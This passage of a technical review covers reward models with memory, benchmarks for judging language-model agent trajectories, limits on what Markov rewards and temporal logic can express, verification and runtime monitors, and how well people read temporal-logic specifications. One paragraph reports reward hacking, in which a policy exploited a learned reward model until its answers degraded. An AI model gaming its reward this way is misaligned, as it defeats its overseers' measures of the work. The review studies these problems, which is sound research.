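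They limited the hidden state to two numbers so that they could plot it. In the Key task, the points formed separate groups for "no key" and "key", with a further split by the agent's starting position, which does not affect the reward.

To imitate unreliable raters, they swapped the totals of some trajectories in the four treasure tasks. On every measure except the step rewards in Timer, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the last LSTM design did as badly as the memoryless model did on clean data.

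None of these experiments involved people or comparisons. The networks trained on exact totals from a program, and randomly swapped labels only crudely imitate human error. Early and colleagues acknowledge this and leave comparisons and human raters to future work.

### Weighting the moments that matter

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, did collect human comparisons. They questioned two assumptions in the standard model, that the reward for a step depends only on that step and that every step counts equally in a person's judgement. Their score for a clip of $H$ steps is

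$$G=\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\hat r_t,$$

where the reward $\hat r_t$ depends on everything in the clip up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip.

The network is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, in which learned attention weights determine how much each position draws on the others. In the first part, each step of the clip can draw only on itself and earlier steps, and the rewards come from this part's output. A final attention layer then lets each step draw on later steps too. A step's weight is the average attention it receives from all the steps, so the weights sum to 1. In a six-move clip, equal weights would be about 0.17 each. If the coffee delivery has a reward of 10 and a weight of 0.3, and every other reward is 0, the clip scores 3.

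The researchers served as the human raters and compared three-second clips. They also used the same answers to train a memoryless model and the LSTM design of Early and colleagues, the first test here of that design on human comparisons. They then used each reward model to train agents on stored trajectories. The table gives average scores. For the first two groups of tasks, 100 is expert level, and the robot-arm figures are success rates. In the rows marked "program", the labels came from the benchmark's own reward instead of from people.

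| Tasks | Labels | True reward | No memory | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | human | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| | program | 58.8 | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Hopping and walking | human | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| | program | 84.4 | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Robot arm | human | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |
| | program | 78.6 | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |

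The transformer did best on average in all three groups when the labels came from people. This is hard to attribute to history-dependent goals, because the transformer also scored almost twice as much as the memoryless model in the maze when the labels came from the program, which follows a Markov reward and so ignores history. Kim and colleagues suspect that access to the past helps the transformer produce a reward that is easier to learn from, even when the goal doesn't depend on history.

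Their backflip experiment is closer to the coffee problem. A one-legged robot had to turn over twice in each jump, so the reward had to depend on how many rotations it had already completed. The robot learned the double backflip from 300 human comparisons, but an agent with a memoryless reward model did not.

The agent never uses the weights. They depend on the whole clip, including steps that have not happened yet when the agent needs its reward, so Kim and colleagues drop them and pay the agent $\hat r_t$ alone. As a result, the agent maximises something different from the score that was fitted to people's choices, and a moment that had little weight in the comparisons counts in full. In the main experiments the agent also has no access to the reward model's memory. When they added the previous step's predicted reward to its input, results got worse, which they put down to a learning algorithm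 tuned for Markov problems. (They also mention a rival to the Bradley-Terry account, in which people judge a clip by its regret, or how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour.)

Attention has since become common in reward models for robots. *CHOP* (2026) trains a small attention model on human preferences to score whole paths for a robot that navigates by camera. On held-out comparisons, the model scored the preferred path higher 83% of the time, with a loss of 0.45, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Wider and deeper versions did no better in validation.

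*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses far more training data but no new human comparisons. Its model starts from a vision-language model and learns from over a million videos, mostly of robots. It estimates progress at each frame of a video and predicts which of two videos better completes a task. The training pairs come from three automatic rules: a successful run beats a failed one, a video of the requested task beats a video of another task, and normal playback beats a version in which part of the video runs backwards. In the paper's robot-learning tests, policies trained with Robometer succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those using the best alternative.

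For successful demonstrations, though, the progress target is the fraction of the video that has elapsed. A model can fit that target by recognising how the later part of a run usually looks, whether or not the robot has met the conditions of the task. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 1,117 real robot videos and 27 evaluators, including Robometer and general models such as GPT-6.1 Sol. The best evaluators were good at ranking complete runs: for at least three quarters of the tasks, they gave their top final score to the run that had completed the most, compared with under half for a random pick.

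Step-by-step judgements were much worse. The hardest set of videos contained wrong objects, wrong destinations, missed items and steps taken before their prerequisites. On these, most evaluators did worse than a rule that ignores the video and always reports progress. Unlike a dropped object, an object placed neatly in the wrong spot looks like success to anyone who hasn't checked the instruction. So would a robot walking into the office without coffee. The set combines several types of mistake, so the results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the order of steps alone.

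### Judging the runs of language-model agents

A language-model agent's trajectory is text made up of the user's messages, the agent's replies, its tool calls and their results. A reward model that is also a language model can read all of it, so it has access to the order of events without a separate hidden state. Whether it uses this information well has to be tested, but most tests of reward models before 2026 covered only single replies or single tool calls.

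Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built Plan-RewardBench to test judgements of whole trajectories. It has 1,171 pairs, each with the same tools and the same user request but two different runs. The pairs cover four situations:

- Planning (484 pairs): the agent has to split a request into parts, use the right tools and respect the user's constraints.
- Error recovery (361 pairs): a tool fails or returns nothing, and the agent has to find out why.
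- Irrelevant or missing tools (275 pairs): the agent should answer directly or admit that it cannot do what the user wants.
- Refusal (51 pairs): at some point the user asks for something harmful. In one example, a long conversation about ordinary hospital IT problems ends with a request for a script to disable a badge check.

About 70% of the trajectories are ordinary runs by various models. The rest contain errors added on purpose, such as a dropped budget limit or a failed call repeated without changes. Some of these differ from a good run only by a small edit to the agent's text, so a judge cannot reject them for style or length.

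A panel of language models graded each trajectory from 1 to 5, and a further check removed pairs where it was doubtful which trajectory was better. Two people then independently judged 291 of the pairs. Their agreement with each other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for refusal. These figures don't measure how often the two people agreed with the language models' labels.

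The evaluators were of three types. Scalar reward models give each trajectory a number on its own, as in the Bradley-Terry setup. Generative reward models and general-purpose language models read both trajectories and name the better one, and the researchers ran each of these comparisons in both orders. Guessing would give 50%. Selected accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Evaluator | Type | Hard planning, many turns | Error recovery | Refusal | Average of all seven categories |
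|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | general model | 68.8 | 73.8 | 55.9 | 70.0 |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scalar | 65.0 | 69.8 | 58.5 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5 | general model | 45.8 | 69.4 | 84.8 | 68.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | scalar | 61.4 | 75.4 | 56.9 | 66.5 |
| RRM-32B | generative | 62.1 | 67.2 | 60.3 | 66.5 |
| Llama-3.2-8B | general model | 36.2 | 51.6 | 49.5 | 50.7 |

Even the best evaluator averaged only 70% accuracy in choosing the better run from each pair. No model did well in every category. GPT-5 did best on refusal but scored 46% on hard planning with many turns, which is no better than chance. That category has only 73 pairs, though, so the low score could easily be luck. Qwen-Plus's narrow lead means little because the model had generated some of the trajectories in the benchmark. These scores probably understate what current evaluators can do, because newer models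 have since replaced GPT-5 and its contemporaries.

Accuracy was fairly steady for inputs under 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and fell sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than chance. The models that read two trajectories at once declined most steeply, probably because they must read twice as much text. That finding is based on few cases, since the longest single trajectory has under 30,000 tokens and the averages for the seven categories are all below 7,000.

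The results differ when length is measured in turns. From the shortest conversations to those with more than 30 turns, accuracy rose from 60% to 66% for the language-model judges and fell from 57% to 52%, close to guessing, for the scalar models. The short conversations mostly come from the category with irrelevant tools, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from that of task type.

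The errors that Wang, Hu and colleagues describe often involve how an earlier event relates to a later one. When a user changed a request halfway through, weak judges preferred the agent that had carried out the original plan well. After a long series of helpful turns, judges often failed to penalise a safety violation at the end. Even when they read the whole trajectory, judges did not always apply the latest instruction or let one serious breach outweigh everything before it.

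An evaluator with these faults can still be useful for choosing among several attempts. In a separate test, an agent made four attempts at each task in a tool-use benchmark, and an evaluator picked one. Picking at random scored 49.3, and always picking the best attempt would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus scored 55.1, achieving just under half of the possible gain over random picks. Skywork's scalar model scored 52.1, and Llama-3.2-8B, which had been near chance on Plan-RewardBench, scored 49.4.

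## What each approach can express

Some tasks have no Markov reward at all, even in an environment with two states and two actions. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved this with an abstract counterexample that translates easily to the office. A robot passes two coffee machines and should come away with exactly one cup. At each machine it either takes a cup or skips, and its state records only which machine it is at. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards at the two machines and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the four possible runs earn:

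| Run | Cups | Return |
|---|---|---|
| take, skip | 1 | $r_1(\text{take})+\gamma\, r_2(\text{skip})$ |
| skip, take | 1 | $r_1(\text{skip})+\gamma\, r_2(\text{take})$ |
| take, take | 2 | $r_1(\text{take})+\gamma\, r_2(\text{take})$ |
| skip, skip | 0 | $r_1(\text{skip})+\gamma\, r_2(\text{skip})$ |

The two correct runs have the same combined score as the two wrong runs, so no choice of numbers can make both correct runs score higher than both wrong ones. As in the coffee task, adding one entry to the state (here "has a cup") solves the problem.

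Abel and colleagues proved that no Markov reward can express some tasks, whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. Because returns are sums of the unknown rewards, the algorithm can treat each requirement that one trajectory or policy rank above another as a linear inequality. It needs a complete description of the environment, which a designer often lacks.

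### Trade-offs, risk and unused options

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examined three families of tasks that Markov rewards mostly cannot express. They treat a task as a ranking of all policies. A Markov reward can always make one chosen policy optimal if that policy is deterministic and uses only the current state. But learning rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

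Memory removes the limit for only some of these tasks. For tasks with multiple objectives, Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can combine several rewards only as a weighted sum, which excludes strict priorities, minimum thresholds and maximising the worst-performing objective.

Suppose the robot has one cup per run and two offices want it. The designer wants to maximise the lower of the two offices' expected numbers of cups. Always serving the same office makes the lower number 0, while tossing a coin gives each office 0.5, so the coin toss is the best policy. Memory does not help a model express this preference, because even if the model scores whole runs, the coin toss's expected score is the average of the scores for "east" and "west", which cannot be higher than both.

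If the robot makes many deliveries per run and the designer wants each run to be balanced, memory does help, because a count of the cups each office has received is enough to score the run. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) proves the general version of this distinction. A score for whole trajectories can include any function of a run's totals, but it cannot express every function of the averages over runs. For example, it cannot express the goal of succeeding at least half the time with no preference for succeeding more often, because a higher chance of success always raises the expected score.

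It is debatable how much is lost. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem derives a numerical score from a few axioms about preferences between gambles. Subramani and colleagues point out that, if only finitely many trajectories are possible, any ranking of gambles over them that no trajectory score can express must violate the axiom of continuity or the axiom of independence. Under independence, mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged. Preferring the coin toss to both fixed policies violates independence, but someone who tosses coins to be fair might reasonably reject that axiom.

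With risk, memory does much better. Given a choice between a certain reward of 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing, an ordinary agent takes the gamble, because its expected reward is 5.5. Economists model caution by applying a function that flattens out, such as the square root, to the total. The certain option is then worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can produce this change. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same way, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then their returns satisfy

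$$G_1 = b\,G_2 + a, \qquad b>0,$$

so the designer can rescale or shift the return but cannot bend it.

An agent that remembers its running total of rewards can receive, at each step, the increase in the square root of that total. Without discounting, a first reward of 5 becomes 2.24 and a second reward of 6 becomes 1.08, which add up to $\sqrt{11}$, or 3.32. A finite automaton can track the running total only if the total takes finitely many values.

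Skalse and Abate call their third family of tasks modal because these tasks concern what is possible. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start", which does not require the robot to go back. In any one known environment, a designer can work out which states allow a return and write an ordinary reward. But no single ordinary reward expresses the task in every environment, unless the modal reward depends on the environment only trivially.

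Memory does not remove this limit, because it holds only what has happened. If a robot takes the same steps and observes the same things in two buildings, but a door silently locks behind it in one of them, any score based on the trajectory is the same for both. LTL has the same limitation. Computation tree logic describes branching futures, so it can express many conditions about what could still happen. Skalse and Abate also sketch but do not test an agent that learns to estimate how well it could still perform a second task, such as returning to the start, and uses that estimate in its reward.

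### Formulas, automata and counting

For goals that a run either meets or fails, computer scientists compare formalisms by the sets of sequences, called languages, that they can define. Finite automata define the regular languages. LTLf defines a smaller class, the star-free languages. A language is star-free if it can be built from single symbols using "either of these", "this, then that" and "everything except", without the star of regular expressions, which means "repeat any number of times".

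The usual expression for a star-free language may still contain a star. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) gives the example of $(ab)^*$, strict alternation between $a$ and $b$. This language contains exactly the sequences that do not start with $b$, do not end with $a$ and never have the same symbol twice in a row. If $a$ is a pickup and $b$ is a delivery, it describes a robot whose tray has room for one cup and is empty at the end.

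"Visit the office an even number of times" is regular but not star-free, so LTLf cannot express it. An LTLf formula can require exactly two visits, or a choice of zero, two or four, but each formula can distinguish consecutive counts only up to some limit. An automaton for this goal needs two states, "even" and "odd", and switches between them at each visit. An engineer who needs the goal can write this automaton directly. LTLf matches the counter-free automata, in which repeating the same block of labels often enough leads to a state that further repetitions do not change. The even-odd automaton is not counter-free because repeated visits keep changing its state.

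No finite automaton can express the goal "make as many deliveries as pickups" if the number of pickups has no upper limit. If an automaton has ten states, at least two of the eleven possible pickup counts from zero to ten, say three and seven, must lead to the same state. After three deliveries, the automaton must then accept both histories or reject both, although only the robot with three pickups has met the goal.

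A reward machine fails for a similar reason if the environment's state does not reveal the count. After three pickups, three deliveries should earn more than seven deliveries, but after seven pickups they should earn less. The machine is in the same state after three pickups as after seven, so it ranks the two options the same way in both cases. If the tray holds at most three cups, an automaton needs only five states, one for each number of cups on the tray from zero to three and one for failure.

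This hierarchy concerns verdicts, and reward machines produce numbers. A single LTL formula gives each run 1 or 0, so it cannot rank hot coffee above cold coffee and cold coffee above none. A reward machine can pay 2, 1 and 0. (STL's robustness scores are graded too, and weighted versions of STL let some clauses count for more than others.)

On endless runs, though, LTL can express rankings that a reward machine with discounting cannot. One example is the formula "never leave the room" and a policy that leaves with probability $p$ at each step. The policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 if $p$ is 0, but with probability 0 if $p$ is positive, because the robot then eventually leaves. Subramani and colleagues prove that a reward machine's value changes only gradually as the policy changes, so it cannot be the same for every positive $p$ but higher at 0. Their proofs cover policies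 that use only the current state, but they add that their negative results carry over to policies with memory.

### What neural networks can recognise

An LSTM can count because it can raise or lower some of the numbers in its memory by a fixed amount at each step. It can add 1 for each pickup and subtract 1 for each delivery, then check whether the total is 0 at the end. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) cites earlier work showing that LSTMs can recognise regular languages and implement counters. On a real computer the count is limited, but a standard 32-bit floating-point number can count by ones to about 16.8 million.

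Transformers look back at the sequence through attention instead of keeping a running memory. Yang, Chiang and Angluin studied a simplified version with hard attention, in which each position attends to exactly one other position. Masks limit that choice to earlier or later positions. Without information about each symbol's position, these transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages, the class that LTLf defines.

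Real transformers use soft attention, which spreads weight over many positions. Li and Cotterell proved that such transformers can express less than LTLf if they have fixed numerical precision and no position information. When attention spreads over too many positions, the individual weights round to zero. These transformers can express only the part of LTL whose sole temporal operator is $P$, meaning "at some earlier step". The corresponding automata never return to a state once they have left it.

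The coffee goal is within this limit. Its automaton moves from "no coffee" to "has coffee" to "delivered", or into "plant broken", and never goes back. Judged from the end of the run, the goal is

$$P(o \wedge P\,c)\ \wedge\ \neg P\,d.$$

It also covers the email rule "no deletion before the first approval", but not "every deletion needs its own approval", because the automaton for the second rule has to return to "not approved" after each deletion.

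Li and Cotterell then trained both types of network to classify sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 41 to 500. Each network had 15 training runs per task, with different random seeds and learning rates. The table gives the accuracy of the best run in per cent, with the average over all runs in brackets:

| Task | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Counting that no finite automaton can do | 83.3 (53.6) | 100 (86.9) |
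| Even or odd number of a symbol | 52.1 (50.6) | 100 (100) |
| Matching brackets, at most two open (a two-cup tray) | 83.4 (64.2) | 100 (99.3) |
| Matching brackets, at most one open (a one-cup tray) | 87.7 (71.5) | 100 (88.8) |
| Which symbol comes first | 100 (99.4) | 100 (100) |

The transformers reached 100% on every task they can solve according to the theory, including several not shown here, and on none of the others.

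A network that can represent a solution may still fail to learn it. The LSTM's best run counted perfectly, but the average of 86.9% means that other runs did not. Yang, Chiang and Angluin mention a similar gap for transformers: researchers have constructed soft-attention transformers that tell even from odd, but training does not find this solution in practice. (Those constructions must use something that Li and Cotterell exclude, such as position information or more precise numbers.)

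A model can also be highly accurate without clearly representing the states it needs to track. In a further experiment, Li and Cotterell trained transformers to predict which symbols could come next. On a language whose automaton returns to earlier states, the best transformer was right 98.3% of the time, but its activations did not cleanly separate the automaton's states. On two languages within the theoretical limit, accuracy was perfect and the activations clearly separated the states.

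These results are a poor guide to what a language-model judge can do. Language models have position information, and Yang, Chiang and Angluin prove that this enlarges the class of languages that hard-attention transformers recognise. More importantly, the limits apply to a transformer that answers in a single pass. They also cite a proof that an idealised transformer that can take many intermediate steps before answering can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. A judge that writes down a running tally of pickups and deliveries as it reads can therefore recognise languages well beyond the star-free ones.

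The choice between an LSTM and a transformer could matter for the smaller reward models in robotics if the goal involves repeated cycles. The experiments do not show how much, because the networks in them learned from a correct label for every sequence rather than from comparisons.

### Qualities without a name

Being able to express many patterns over sequences of symbols is of little use if the symbols leave out what people care about. Suppose two robots fetch coffee by the same route, but one spills half of it. If the only propositions are c, o and d, both runs have the labels {c}, none, none, {o}. No LTLf formula or automaton that reads only these labels can distinguish the two runs.

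A reward model that takes video of the robot as input can learn from people's choices to score the full cup higher, even if nobody mentions spilling. Subramani and colleagues note that researchers often use reward learning for tasks like the backflip, which are hard to write down but easy to judge.

An engineer who notices the problem can add a proposition for "spilled", or use STL to limit the tilt of the tray. A vision-language model can detect the new proposition from a short description, as in RM-VLM, but someone has to think of it first. Subramani and colleagues avoid the issue in their proofs by giving every possible step in the environment its own proposition. That would take a few hundred propositions on the 108-square office floor, and it would not work for a robot that sees through a camera.

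The network cannot account for the coffee's temperature if nothing in its input depends on that temperature. It may also encode qualities that nobody cares about, as the learned hidden state in the key-and-treasure task encoded the agent's starting position.

### Outcomes that people cannot rank

A reward model trained on comparisons gives each run a score, so for any two runs, either one is better or they are exactly equal. But a person may be unable to say which of two runs is better without considering them equal. For example, run $A$ might deliver the coffee but break a plant, while run $B$ does neither. The Bradley-Terry model can predict 0.5 for this pair by giving both runs the same score.

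Now suppose run $A^+$ is the same as $A$ but a little faster. The person prefers $A^+$ to $A$ but still cannot rank $A^+$ against $B$. No set of scores fits all three judgements. If $A$ and $B$ have equal scores and $A^+$ scores higher than $A$, then $A^+$ must also score higher than $B$. With a lead of 1, the model predicts that people will choose $A^+$ over $B$ 73% of the time because $A^+$ is slightly faster, even though the person had not decided between the coffee and the plants.

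A goal written as a formula ranks every pair of policies if the agent maximises the probability of satisfying it. The same is true of all 17 formalisms that Subramani and colleagues compared, including LTL and reward machines. Abel and colleagues let the designer's task leave some pairs unranked, but a reward that expresses the task still ranks those pairs.

An automaton can leave some outcomes unranked relative to each other if its states have a partial order instead of rewards, as in preference automata. For the coffee robot, "delivered, plants intact" would rank highest and "not delivered, plant broken" lowest. "Delivered, plant broken" and "not delivered, plants intact" would fall between them, with neither ranked above the other. Runs are then compared by the states in which they end. There may be several policies left, none better than the others, and the designer has to decide how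 the agent should choose among them.

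## What can be checked, by machine and by people

A coffee robot trained on a formula can fail in three ways. Its policy may violate the formula. The formula may contradict itself, so that no policy could satisfy it. Or the policy may satisfy a consistent formula that doesn't describe what people wanted. Software can detect the first two failures for many written goals. People have to judge whether the goal is the right one, and experiments suggest that they are bad at doing this by reading the formula.

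### Computing the chance of success

A model checker takes a model of the environment, a policy and a formula, and computes the probability that a run satisfies the formula. It works on the product of the environment and the automaton, in which each state pairs a square with a memory state. Once the policy is fixed, the chance of success from each pair depends only on the chances at the pairs that can come next.

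Suppose a plant stands next to (4, 5) and the robot sometimes slips. Moving left from the start, (4, 6), takes it to the coffee machine 90% of the time and down to (4, 5) the other 10%. Any move from (4, 5) succeeds 90% of the time, leaves the robot where it is 8% of the time and lands it on the plant 2% of the time. All other moves always succeed. The policy is to fetch the coffee and go straight to the office. If the robot slips to (4, 5) without coffee, it goes back up to the start.

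Let $x$ be the chance of success at (4, 5) with coffee. The robot delivers, stays put or breaks the plant, so

$$x = 0.9\cdot 1 + 0.08\,x + 0.02\cdot 0, \qquad x = 0.978.$$

Without coffee, let $a$ be the chance at (4, 6) and $b$ the chance at (4, 5). Then

$$a = 0.9\,x + 0.1\,b, \qquad b = 0.9\,a + 0.08\,b,$$

which gives $a = 0.976$ and $b = 0.955$. The policy therefore satisfies the formula with a probability of 97.6%. A larger problem has more equations of the same form, one for each pair. To find the best policy instead of checking a given one, the program takes the maximum over the possible actions in each equation. For endless goals such as patrolling, it looks for groups of pairs that the robot can never leave, and computes the probability of ending up in a group that meets the automaton's acceptance condition.

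The checker's result is exact for the model, but the model may be wrong. If the robot really lands on the plant 5% of the time and stays put 5% of the time, the true figure is 94.2%. The labels may be wrong too. If the coffee machine is empty on 5% of runs, the checker still reports 97.6%, although the office gets its coffee only about 93% of the time.

Small errors in the model do much more damage when the goal has no time limit. Suppose a patrolling robot never breaks a plant in the model but actually breaks one every 10,000 steps on average. The computed probability of "never break a plant" is 1, but the true probability is 0 because a robot that patrols forever will eventually break one. An engineer who watches the robot for 1,000 steps has a 90% chance of seeing no accident. Yang and colleagues base their impossibility proof on this kind of gap between computed and true probability,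 since however long the engineer watches, some environment contains a transition too rare to show up.

These equations also need a finite list of states, which a neural network with its own memory does not provide. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) instead write the network and the environment as linear constraints for each time step, so the number of constraints grows with every step. A solver then searches for a run that violates the formula. If there is none, the formula holds on every run that the environment model allows, which is a stronger guarantee than a high probability. They prove that an algorithm can always decide whether a formula with a time limit holds. Without a time limit the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer every case, but their program sometimes succeeds by finding a set of states that the system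 starts in and can never leave. They tested simple recurrent networks in standard benchmark environments.

### Comparing two goals and watching one run

A program can check whether a formula contradicts itself by translating it into an automaton and looking for a path from the starting state to an accepting one. If no path exists, no run can satisfy the formula. The coffee goal would fail this test if "never enter the office" were added to it.

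A similar search shows whether two goals are the same. The program runs both automata on the same labels and looks for a reachable pair of states in which one accepts and the other rejects. For example, it can compare the coffee goal with a looser version that leaves out the order, $F\,c \wedge F\,o \wedge G\,\neg d$. After the labels {o}, {c}, the coffee automaton is in "has coffee" and rejects, while the looser one has recorded both visits and accepts. No shorter sequence separates them. The coffee automaton has four states and the looser one needs five, so the program has at most 20 pairs to search. If a complete search found no such pair, the two automata would agree on sequences of every length.

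This test doesn't use a model of the environment, so it can find differences that never matter in practice. For example, it distinguishes $F(c \wedge X F\,o)$ from $F(c \wedge F\,o)$, but the difference matters only if the coffee machine and the office can share a square.

A monitor checks a single run while it happens. It updates one automaton state after each label and raises an alarm once the run can no longer satisfy the formula. For the coffee goal, this happens when a plant breaks. A monitor can also prevent violations if it receives an action before the action takes effect. A monitor in front of the email agent's delete tool would block every call until the user had approved, but it would have to recognise approval in what the user wrote.

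Monitors for STL can report the robustness score instead of a verdict. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) feeds the results of such monitoring back to a robot's planner so it can revise its plan. On a benchmark with altered conditions, the system succeeded in 54% to 89% of attempts in five of six settings, well ahead of the alternatives, but it also differed from them in ways other than the monitoring.

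Monitoring needs correct labels but no environment model, and it covers only the observed runs. If 1,000 independent runs contain no violation, an engineer can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 0.3%, provided that later runs take place under the same conditions. For some goals, a monitor can never give a verdict. A patrol robot that has not visited room a for an hour may still go back, so no finite run violates $G\,F\,a$.

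### Tests that stand in for proof

A reward model has no written goal to check it against. Its rankings are always consistent, because it gives every run one score, but that can hide contradictions in the raters' answers it was trained on. If raters consistently prefer run $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$, the best fit gives all three runs the same score.

Learned preference models are usually tested for accuracy on held-out comparisons, which people have judged but the model has not trained on. Because the answers come from people, this test gives direct evidence of what they wanted, which no calculation on a formula does. But accuracy is an average, so it can miss rare errors. If the model misjudges a sequence that occurs in one run in 10,000, a test of 1,000 comparisons, or 2,000 runs, has an 82% chance of not including the sequence. Even in a very large test, getting every comparison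 with that sequence wrong would lower accuracy by only about 0.02 percentage points.

The sequence may not stay rare, because if the model wrongly gives it a high score, an agent trained on that score will learn to produce it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a case from mathematics, where a model was trained using rewards from a learned model that classified its answers as correct or incorrect. After about 450 rounds of training, the rewards differed greatly from the scores given by a separate model, GPT-4o, and towards the end of training the answers got much worse as scored by GPT-4o.

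Engineers can target such sequences with handwritten probe trajectories. The two six-move runs from the office floor, which a model without memory must score equally, make a good probe. An engineer can then put 10, 50 or 500 steps between the coffee and the delivery, or add a second trip to the machine, and check whether the correct run still scores higher.

There are too many sequences to probe them all. With four possible labels per step (c, o, d or none), there are about a million sequences of ten steps and about a trillion of twenty. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that, in the worst case, a checker that can only query the model has to try every one. Knowing the network's design may not help much. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) examines how many labelled examples it takes to rule out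 every other function that a transformer of a given size could compute. For some functions the number is manageable, but it can become exponential if the transformer has one more attention head and slightly more width.

The remaining option is to inspect the model's memory. Early and colleagues could plot their model's memory because they knew in advance that two numbers would be enough for each task, and they had the true rewards for comparison. Someone who trains on human judgements usually has neither advantage. Separate clusters for "key" and "no key" are still good evidence that a network tracks the key on the plotted runs, but other runs might fall between the clusters.

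### Proofs about networks with memory

Researchers can prove some things about recurrent networks, but nothing as broad as "this model always prefers coffee first". Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, try to prove that a network will classify one particular input sequence the same way if every measurement in it changes by no more than a small amount. Their program computes lower and upper bounds for each neuron and carries them forward through the steps. The bounds are loosest for neurons whose input could be positive or negative, and they get looser with each step.

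In the worked example, the correct class scores at least 0.18, but another class might reach 0.21, so the proof fails. The program then considers two cases, one where the input to an early neuron is positive and one where it is negative. The correct class scores at least 0.23 against at most 0.19 in one case, and at least 0.27 against at most 0.17 in the other. It scores higher in both cases, which completes the proof.

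Splitting 30 neurons like this could produce over a billion cases, so Lin and Hong split only those with the most influence on the result. They tested plain recurrent classifiers on pen strokes of handwritten digits and on small images fed in piece by piece. For a reward model, a proof of this type could show that slight errors in the robot's measured position don't change a verdict. It would not cover swapping the order of the visits to the coffee machine and the office, because that is a large change to the input. Other certificates do cover some discrete changes. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) cites work that certifies LSTMs against specified edits to a text.

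Transformers are harder to verify, at least in theory. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that verifying a simplified class of transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the transformer. It also cites a proof that the problem is undecidable for the soft attention used in real language models if numerical precision is unlimited. These are worst-case results, and practical networks may be easier to verify.

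*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) comes closest to certifying a preference-trained reward model, but it covers only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a score. The method computes how far that layer's weights could change before an answer's score moved from above average to below, or the reverse. Training then gives less weight to answers where a small change would cause this. A score can be robust to such changes and still be wrong, and the method does not cover errors in earlier layers.

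Engineers can also extract an automaton from a network and check the automaton instead, but the results apply to the network only as far as the two agree.

### Can people tell what a formula allows?

Advocates of temporal logic often argue that people can read a formula and see what it permits. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made claims like this, and none had tested them on people other than the authors.

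They then tested 62 participants using a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red players, who never moved. Participants saw a starting position and an STL specification, and had to say whether the specification was valid (every plan that satisfied it would win), whether no plan could satisfy it, or whether some plan could satisfy it and still lose. Each person judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60.

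Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the cases were valid, so a participant who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer. They were right on most valid specifications and wrong on most that allowed a loss, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

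The unfamiliar symbols do not seem to explain the result. Some cases showed the raw formula, some an indented English version and some a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but the format didn't significantly affect their accuracy. Longer or more deeply nested specifications weren't significantly harder either, though none had more than 49 symbols.

People who knew formal methods did somewhat better on average. The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar with the field were highly confident, but their confidence was not measurably higher when they were right. The others were slightly more confident when they were right. This is a small group, and Siu and colleagues add that experts in formal methods don't necessarily have practice in checking specifications by hand.

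Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to help people judge whether a specification was valid. In their version, a robot had to reach a target within 30 steps and keep away from the red players. Fifty-five people each judged ten cases as "valid" or "invalid", so guessing would give 50%. Some participants only read the specification. Others had to support each "valid" answer with three winning example runs and each "invalid" answer with one losing run. In one of the groups that gave examples, a monitor also rejected any run that broke the specification.

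| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Writing example runs | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Writing example runs with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups beat chance, but the differences in accuracy between them were not significant. Without feedback, 34% of the example runs broke the specification they were meant to satisfy. But when a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have written runs that satisfied it. This fits the suspicion of Siu and colleagues, since three winning runs that satisfy the rules do not show that a losing one is impossible. One participant took the opposite approach and imagined a robot trying to get caught.

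### Judging examples instead of formulas

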